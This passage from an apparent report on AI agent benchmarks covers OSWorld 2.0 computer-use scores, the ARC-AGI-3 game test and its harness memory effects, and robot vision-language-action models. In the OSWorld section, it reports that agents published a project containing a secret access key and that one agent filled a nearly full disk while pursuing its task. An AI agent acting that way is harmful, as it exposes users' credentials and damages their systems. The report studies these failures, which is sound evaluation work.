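| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Simular, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | not given | OpenAI, on the tasks that need no internet |
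| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 | not given | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | not given | Google, best of three runs on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | Snorkel AI, which helped to build the test |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | Meta, in its own harness |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | The developers of OSWorld 2.0 |

The first and third rows do not allow a fair comparison of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks (82 of 108, according to *RSIAgent*). The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no score for Fable 5.1, but it lists Opus 5 at 70.2 on the subset. That is close to Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 on the whole test, so using the subset may not change scores much, but nobody has shown how Anthropic's changes affected Fable 5.1's score.

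The step limit can affect scores more than the choice of model. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7 with 150 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3. With 500 steps, they scored 49.5 and 49.1. GPT-5.5 grouped several actions into each step, while Claude took one action at a time and ran out of steps sooner. Harnesses also differ in the actions they allow. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents mostly worked through the mouse and keyboard, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its agent type commands directly to the operating system.

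Even so, computer use has improved a lot since METR's comparison. If every task in OSWorld 2.0 took the median time of 1.6 hours, a strict score of 41.7 would imply a time horizon of about 65 minutes under METR's assumption about task length. This is a crude estimate from one company's run on modified tasks, but it is far longer than two minutes. Horizons on software tasks have also grown, so computer use may not have caught up.

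The longer tasks also show what can go wrong when an agent can use a whole computer. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that published a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another agent found that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were left, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Both were pursuing the goal they had been given. Such mistakes are harmless on a virtual machine, but the scores alone don't show whether an agent should work unsupervised on a real computer.

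### Better sight or better reasoning

Newer models are better at almost everything, so a rising score on a desktop test doesn't show that they see better. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6 on OSWorld 2.0, a desktop test, up from 65.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also rose from 76.9 to 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements in screenshots, and from 83.0 to 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Either of these improvements could have contributed to the higher OSWorld score.

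Some 2025 entries in Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results come closer to an experiment, because they change one component of an agent. With a limit of 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0 per cent of the tasks alone and 51.0 per cent in a harness with Jedi-7B, a small model that specialises in grounding, or locating elements on the screen. Much of the gain probably came from better grounding, although the harness may have helped in other ways.

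In other entries, the locating model stays the same and the reasoning model changes. An agent that used GTA1, another model for locating elements, scored 53.1 per cent with o3 and 63.4 per cent with the newer GPT-5. Agents in 2025 therefore seem to have gained from both better grounding and greater general ability. For o3, the larger gain came from grounding, which fits the finding about inaccurate clicks.

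By mid-2026, clicking was no longer the main obstacle for agents. OSWorld 2.0 reports that they usually carried out individual actions well but failed because they forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. Better vision would not help an agent remember a spending limit it had read two hours earlier. No model spent more than 7 per cent of its effort on finding and repairing its own mistakes. Success rates also fell as tasks got longer: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met the strict standard on 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes, but on none over 163 minutes.

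A computer-use score may reflect little use of the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78 per cent of its effort to writing code, handling files directly and calling other programs. It did well when a task could be solved that way and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Its partial score was about the same as that of Opus 4.7, but it was 7 points ahead on tasks that needed precise visual judgement and 9 points behind on tasks where the agent had to know when to consult the user.

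To isolate the effect of sight, researchers would have to run one current model in one harness on the same tasks with text only, with screenshots only and with both. The tasks should include some that the text covers fully and some that it doesn't. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what this needs. It has 300 tasks in 20 web applications and supplies every page as both an accessibility tree and a screenshot. It also has 79 tasks that depend on sound or video. An agent without sight can request a transcript of a video, but one of the questions is whether a cyclist filmed his ride from his own point of view, and a transcript may not reveal that.

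The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3 per cent of the tasks in their own company's coding harness. In a generic harness, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, each completed 30.3 per cent. Both the model and the harness changed between these results, so the difference can't be attributed to either one, or to sight. Running GPT-6.1 Sol again in the same harness without screenshots would show how much of its 62.3 per cent depends on seeing the page.

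## Tests on unfamiliar games without instructions

Language models' training data include manuals and forum posts about spreadsheets and online shops, so a score on a desktop test reflects both prior knowledge and what the model works out during the test. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test that relies as little as possible on prior knowledge. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

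ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games that designers made by hand. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. DeepMind's AdA also had to discover hidden rules, but it was given its goal from the start and had trained on tasks from the same generator as its test tasks.

### How the earlier ARC tests leaked into training

Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019, a set of rule-finding puzzles on coloured grids like the ones Beger and colleagues gave to models as text and as pictures. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how scores rose. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles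 that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning entries scored 24 per cent that year and 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC Prize kept the scoring tasks secret, but it believes the leading commercial models had in effect practised for them. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something in the training data. ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC, yet in its reasoning the model treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

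This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but not how many of its correct answers depended on that. Practice can also teach a model to solve new tasks rather than memorise old ones, as Raventós and colleagues' small models did once their training covered enough different tasks. But a model that has practised on millions of grid puzzles may adapt quickly to grid puzzles and to little else.

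### Games with nothing explained

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo key or click any cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic notions, such as that objects persist and collide. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to plan the runs so that ghosts hold switches open.

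Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter.

ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities, and the ghost game requires all four. The player has to press keys to see what they do (exploration), work out that rewinding creates a ghost (modelling), guess what would complete the level (goal-setting), and put the runs in the right order (planning).

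The paper calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy", but the games test only a limited form of it. ARC Prize tells the model in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to work out what counts as winning, but it does not choose the goal itself. A high score is therefore evidence of what a system can do unaided, but not of which goals it would pursue.

In the official test, models receive each frame as text, with a code for the colour of every cell. The designers made the games turn-based because they wanted to test reasoning rather than perception.

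ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. It publishes 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 private for its contest. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

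### Scoring by the number of actions

An agent that tries everything will eventually stumble on many solutions, so the score depends on how few actions it needs. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, then:

level score S = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1.15

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here n is the number of levels, and an unfinished level scores 0. The game score also can't exceed the score for completing the same levels at exactly the human pace. (The paper's printed formula puts the limit of 1.15 inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115 per cent as the maximum, and Fox and colleagues write the formula as above.)

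Squaring sharply lowers the score for wasted moves. In the paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the agent 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Suppose a game has five levels and a person needs 20 actions for each. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1.15, 1 and 0.25, so its game score is (1.15 + 2 + 0.75)/15, or 26 per cent. If it had taken 10 actions on each of these levels, the formula would give 46 per cent, but the limit for three completed levels is 6/15, or 40 per cent.

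The number h is the median result among people who completed the level, such as the third-best of five. It excludes people who gave up, so it is a stricter standard than the performance of the average visitor to the testing centre. When ARC Prize states that humans score 100 per cent, it means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

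### The first models to play

At release, no leading model reached 1 per cent on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10. Much simpler software had done better in a 2025 trial contest on three hidden games. The winner, a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those, scored 12.58 per cent.

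The next generation did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models worked out what an action did but not how to use it to solve the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two to solve the game, which required turning the container and then pouring paint to copy a target picture. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply.

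A third problem appeared after Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can complete a level without finding out which explanation of it is correct. A wrong lesson from one level can then hurt the agent's performance on the next.

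ARC Prize also observed that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but didn't settle on it. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning was unavailable in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted the model to explain itself.

### What a model keeps between moves

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. This puzzled its developers because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a long commercial game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest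 messages. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back over about 40 frames at most.

OpenAI changed two settings, neither of which contained any information about the games. One preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

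OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the test and allowed general settings that are open to every customer. ARC Prize now reports separate results for two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

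In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, in per cent, for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: own notes only | Provider Adapter: reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
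| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At maximum effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score by 36 points without any change to the model. The Standard harness erases whatever the model worked out but didn't write down, and, as in the four-door example, an agent can use only what it still remembers.

Astra scored almost the same at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved, but with notes alone, its score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. A model that thinks longer may be able to reconstruct what it has lost, or may write better notes. The odd result at the no-reasoning setting may have a similar cause, since a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness can keep. ARC Prize did not test either explanation.

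The maximum-effort run also cost more with notes alone ($26,098) than with reasoning preserved ($17,332). Even the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

The right-hand column is the better estimate of what Astra can do in ordinary use, since developers normally leave these settings on. The left-hand column measures the narrower skill of knowing what to write down. That skill still matters for oversight because anyone can read the notes, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which is the more effective form of memory.

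### Pictures, text and a complete record

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a harness for GPT-5.6 Sol in stages and scored each version on the 25 public games. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The first score comes from ARC Prize.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, frames as text | 13.33 |
| Frames as pictures | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
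| One continuous conversation, compacted when full | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 |
| Every past frame stored, for the model to look up and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

Pictures alone added 34 points, although they contained no information that was missing from the text. ARC Prize had concluded that perception was not what limited models. That seems to be true with a good harness but not with ARC Prize's own. When Han and colleagues put text back into the finished harness, the score stayed about the same.

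Sight seems to have made up for poor memory here, whereas the earlier example with coloured doors showed that sight can be useless without memory. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture, so pictures may have let the model keep more of the game in view. Pictures might also make shapes and distances easier to grasp. The experiment can't rule this out, because scores near 99 leave no room for pictures to show an advantage, and the finished harness differed from the official one in several ways besides memory.

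The results also update Beger and colleagues' finding that the models of 2025 did far worse at grid puzzles with pictures than with text. By autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could play equally well from text and from pictures of much larger grids, at least when it could enlarge the pictures. A small open model seems to have benefited from pictures too. ARC Prize awarded its first contest prize of the year to Tufa Labs, whose agent could consult a picture, the text or a zoom tool. The team credited its gains to multimodality and better base models, and found that hand-made tools for the games hurt performance.

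Storing the past frames added 24 points, far more than the note files did. Fox and colleagues found a similar result with text. They gave coding agents a log of every frame and action, which the agents could search with programs. This raised scores on the public games by 16 to 21 points, depending on the model, while extra tools for writing notes added little. An agent taking notes has to decide what to record before it knows which details will matter, but with a full log it can look them up later. The LaMer agent did better without its raw record, but it could not search that record for the parts it needed.

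Even Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.50 per cent at release, reached 42.4 per cent on the public games in this set-up. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and the coding tools also helped, but the first official scores clearly understated what the models of March 2026 could do.

### Astra's shorthand and tools

Astra wrote unusually compact notes in a notation that nobody had given it. In a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered plan for the parts in colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which cell controlled which part, or the turn number with the player's position and direction.

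ARC Prize also ran Astra in Fox and colleagues' harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs amount to a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, and people can read them.

Agents can do well without writing a model of the game. Han and colleagues' harness brought Claude Opus 5 to 100 per cent on the public games without one. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared agents that built a game model with agents that didn't, using the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Every version averaged at least 98.68 on the public games, but a working game model reduced the number of actions. The GPT-6.2 models benefited from having an executable game model. The Claude models didn't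 build one unprompted, and improved when the harness automatically repaired a game model whose predictions had failed.

At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. The comparison favours AI in two ways. Human testers earned a bonus for finishing a game, but not for using few actions. Also, only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can consider many possibilities before it makes a move.

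Learning a system in few actions is still useful when every attempt has consequences. For example, an agent that needs 20 attempts to understand a purchasing system may place 19 wrong orders.

### How far a perfect score carries

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, all in November 2026. Memory still makes a large difference. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 100 per cent to 70.3 in the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 led with 81.2.

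Some smaller models do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but fail at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games. A model that can infer a rule from given examples evidently can't always collect the examples itself, although a better harness might narrow the gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It ran on a single graphics processor without internet access.

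Leakage is the most serious doubt about the commercial scores. Memorising the public games wouldn't help much, because ARC Prize gave the hidden ones largely different mechanics. But a developer could train a model on thousands of generated games in the same style, and a generic harness wouldn't prevent that. ARC Prize didn't examine this possibility in its analysis of Astra. The semi-private games also pass through the developers' servers during testing, which ARC Prize acknowledges as a small risk.

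The contest gives cleaner evidence on this point because its agents run offline on games that ARC Prize guards closely. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. Leaked games probably do not explain that score, but the entrants designed their agents for this kind of game, and ARC Prize has shown that such designs can transfer poorly. In a harness whose builders had seen only three of the games, Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0 on another.

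The results are strong evidence that the best systems can now learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from their own actions. It is less certain that they learn other things as readily. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and one observation can be enough to learn what it does. Each game has a fixed goal, and, as in the training experiments, the player learns immediately when it has succeeded and loses little by making a mistake. An agent in a company's accounts department may not have these advantages, and its colleagues also change the records while it works.

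ARC Prize itself acknowledges several of these limits and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The organization is preparing a successor test, ARC-AGI-4, for the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

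## Trials with robots

A robot needs multimodal abilities to see what is in front of it and move in response. It must also learn how to learn, because no developer can train it in advance for every kitchen or factory. The results of its actions are often harder to predict and undo than those in a game, since the same push may slide one box and tip over another, and a dropped glass stays broken.

The leading systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that build them, which also choose the tasks and count the successes.

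### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers usually start with a model that already handles text and images, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion weights and controls a robot in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including up to six earlier frames taken a second apart. The robot also supplies the positions of its joints, and the user gives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
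2. An encoder turns the images into vectors like those the model uses for words. The largest part of the model, which the company adapted from Google's Gemma 3, processes images and words together.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the larger network's internal activity. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a plan of 50 short movements.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots. Meanwhile, the model works out the next ones from newer images.

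Because the model receives new images so often, the robot can adjust if a shirt slips. Robots must also respond faster than computer-use agents. An agent at a desktop can take several seconds to choose a click, but a robot that paused that long while pouring coffee would overfill the cup. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training to keep the movements smooth.

The model learns by imitation. Training adjusts the weights to raise, at least approximately, this quantity:

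average of log P(recorded movements | recent observations, prompt)

The formula includes no reward for finishing the job, so a model trained on clumsy recordings will learn to be clumsy. Ai and colleagues still wanted to use clumsy recordings, and even failures, because these recordings show the robot in more varied situations. They labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the model is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

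### What RT-2 gained from the web

The term "vision-language-action model" comes from *RT-2* (2023), by Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They represented each robot movement as a short string of whole numbers, most of which gave a change in the gripper's position or angle on a scale with 256 steps. A model already trained on web text and images could then produce movements the same way it produced words.

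To find out what the web data contributed, the researchers trained versions of the model with and without it. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

| Training | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings only | 9 | not tried |
| Web data first, then robot recordings | 42 | 52 |
| Web data first, then robot recordings mixed with web data | 44 | 63 |

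The first row probably exaggerates the benefit of web data, because a network this large needs more training data than the robot recordings provided. RT-1, a much smaller earlier model with far less general pretraining, succeeded 32 per cent of the time in similar tests. The best version of RT-2 still succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. Keeping web data in the training mix with the robot recordings made little difference to the smaller version of RT-2 but raised the larger version's success rate by 11 points.

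The web data helped the robot recognise things. When told to move a banana to the sum of two plus one, it moved the banana to the number 3, although its robot recordings contained no arithmetic. Brohan and colleagues found that the robot could apply familiar movements, such as picking up and placing, to more objects and in response to more instructions, but gained no new kinds of movement.

### Learning from one demonstration

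Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a robot that attempts a new task after a single demonstration, with no change to its weights.

The model's context holds 30 seconds of video, other sensor readings and movements. An operator inserts a 3- to 12-second recording of the task, made either by a person using a pair of handheld grippers or by the robot itself. The recording includes sensor readings and the grippers' movements. The rest of the context holds the robot's current observations, which the system keeps updating. The robot starts the task immediately, and the model produces 100 movement commands a second.

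Generalist tested ten short tasks, such as handling zips, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. It also tried fine-tuning the model with very few gradient steps, or updates to its weights.

| Data for the new task | Gradient steps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% on ten tasks |
| One minute of demonstrations | 1 | 66.5% on one held-out task |
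| Five minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on ten tasks |

Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. The fine-tuned models had about fifty times as many demonstrations, so the gap between 59 and 83 per cent doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better method. In some cases, putting a demonstration in the context worked better than taking one to five gradient steps on the same data.

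A success rate of 59 per cent would not let a robot work alone for long. If a job had three such steps and failures were independent, the robot would complete the job about 21 per cent of the time. At 83 per cent per step, that would rise to 57 per cent. Generalist also placed two separate demonstrations in the robot's context, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out. The robot joined the two tasks, adding connecting movements that neither recording contained. The company gives no success rate for the combination.

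It also gives no success rate for the ten tasks without a demonstration, so it is unclear how much the demonstration contributed to the 59 per cent. A robot trained on recordings of homes and warehouses might put a marker in a nearby cup even without a demonstration. Models that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour. A model that imitates people would also do this if people often tidy up in the recordings, so the behaviour need not reflect a goal of the robot's own. Running the ten tasks with no demonstration, and again with a demonstration of the wrong task, would show how much the correct demonstration adds.

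A demonstration recorded entirely in a simulator could also prompt the real robot, even though Generalist's training data contained no simulations. The robot coped with different positions and sizes of objects. In some cases a person did the task with their own hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot reproduced it. This is harder than copying another robot, because the model has to find gripper movements that achieve what fingers did. Generalist shows examples of both kinds of demonstration but doesn't say how often the robot succeeds.

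The most inventive behaviour came from fine-tuned models. Generalist trained one on five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead, it swept the block with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Another model, fine-tuned with a single gradient step to put a block in a bowl, removed a sheet of paper that was covering the bowl.

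Generalist reports that this kind of improvisation gets stronger with fewer gradient steps, presumably because the model stays closer to its original training. Developers may therefore have to choose between a robot that does one job reliably and one that copes better when something is out of place.

### Whether the robot learns or remembers

GEN-1.5 learned only to predict the next movement in continuous stretches of recorded activity, with no meta-training. An inserted demonstration creates a jump in time that never occurred in its training.

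Generalist offers two possible explanations for the ability but has tested neither. Physical activity may be "bursty", like the training data that produced in-context learning in small transformers. Physical work is also repetitive, as when someone packs one box after another, and a model that predicts it well may learn to continue a cycle.

Generalist describes this kind of adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to training. That would fit Todd and colleagues' finding that examples can trigger a procedure a language model already has. In support of its description, Generalist notes that ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent. This is weak evidence, since a small change in weights can greatly change a network's behaviour.

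The robot's use of the dustpan is harder to explain as memorization. Generalist searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar. But a search by description could miss the same movement with a different object, such as someone scooping flour with a measuring cup. The robot may have combined things it had learned separately.

Researchers tested language models by reversing the labels in their examples, and a similar test would work for robots. One demonstration would put red blocks in the left bowl and blue blocks in the right, and another would reverse this. A robot that followed whichever demonstration it received would have to be using the demonstration, not just habits from training. A movement unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test. If demonstrations only remind the model of movements it learned in training,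 a robot could still pick up many useful jobs in seconds, but it would fail at unusual ones, and its owner might not know in advance which jobs those were.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of the model described above, reports that a robot folded T-shirts although no recording showed that type of robot folding laundry. The robot has two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms in the folding recordings and stand at the sides of the table, so the model had to fold differently.

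Physical Intelligence's robot model succeeded 80 per cent of the time when folding shirts with a different set of arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company compared the model with people who had operated robots remotely for an average of 375 hours and had folded shirts with the original arms, but never with the different ones. The people succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, according to a summary of the research published by OpenMOSS. On average, they completed 90.9 per cent of the task, compared with the model's 85.6 per cent.

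The model's training data showed the UR5e arms doing other tasks, though they were among the least common robots in it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can combine a task and a robot from its training data, even if the data never showed them together. It doesn't show that the model could control a completely unfamiliar robot. The people were also on their first attempts and would probably have improved with practice, whereas the model has access to only the last few seconds and would need more training to improve.

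The company also tried a task for which it had collected no demonstrations, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When told only to do the task, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of it. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coached attempts, the company used the instructions to fine-tune the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. It had learned the order of the steps from speech and the movements from earlier training. The coach doesn't have to know how to operate a robot.

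Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model follows instructions that contradict its training recordings, in which robots clearing a table put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the opposite, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. A model that only recognised the scene and repeated the usual actions would fail this test.

A separate model can also generate a picture of what π0.7's cameras should show when the next step is complete, which π0.7 then uses as a goal. These pictures helped it follow unusual instructions, such as to pick up "an object I would use to eat soup". A picture can show details that an instruction leaves out, such as how to grip a fridge door to open it.

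### Gemini Robotics up to version 2.5

Google DeepMind's robot models have also become better at working across different robots. The company reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another without separate training for each (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a version that controls a whole humanoid, including its legs, where earlier ones had controlled only the upper body. In this system, one model, ER 2, plans the task, talks to people and tracks progress, while another produces the movements.

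A smaller model, On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself. Parada reports that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine gives results for two robots that appeared only in this final stage of training. As the developers added data, success rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on a robot called SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on one called Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7 and 33.3 per cent. Adapting to a new body is therefore much easier than it was, but it still takes data, and SO101 still failed nearly half the time. DeepMind's documentation lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses of On-Device 2.

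Hands with several fingers were difficult even for the full-sized Gemini Robotics 2. The table shows success rates for one version of the model on two robots, as reported by gmagazine.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
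| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sort tools into sets | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The table doesn't show that the hands caused the lower scores, because the tasks also differ. But a hand with 22 joints gives the model far more to control at once than a gripper that opens and closes. Results can also depend heavily on the details of a task. The robot succeeded much less often at screwing in a light bulb than at unscrewing one, perhaps because it had to line up the thread first.

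To work alone, a robot must also recognise how much of a task it has completed. In tests of ER 2, the planning model sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It did better at finding a specific moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. In earlier experiments with games and simulations, a program supplied the information about progress.

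DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. In DeepMind's tests on more than 200 tasks, the model's success rate was 1.3 to 2 times that of an earlier model, depending on the type of task, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Success rates rose far more on some individual tasks, from 5 to 100 per cent for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0 to 70 for untying a ribbon, from 0 to 52 for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 0 to 40 for folding trousers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity" with 22-joint hands. That seems premature for a model that fails at most attempts to fold trousers, whichever hands it used in that test.

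In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and placed them in trays in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. If that figure applies to each bracket, the robot would get about 20 wrong in every 500. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, says the trial took place on working production lines in Hungary and Germany and that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran.

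Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real production line. This kind of adaptation is very different from GEN-1.5's few seconds of adaptation. The success rate was also much higher than GEN-1.5's, although the tasks were different.

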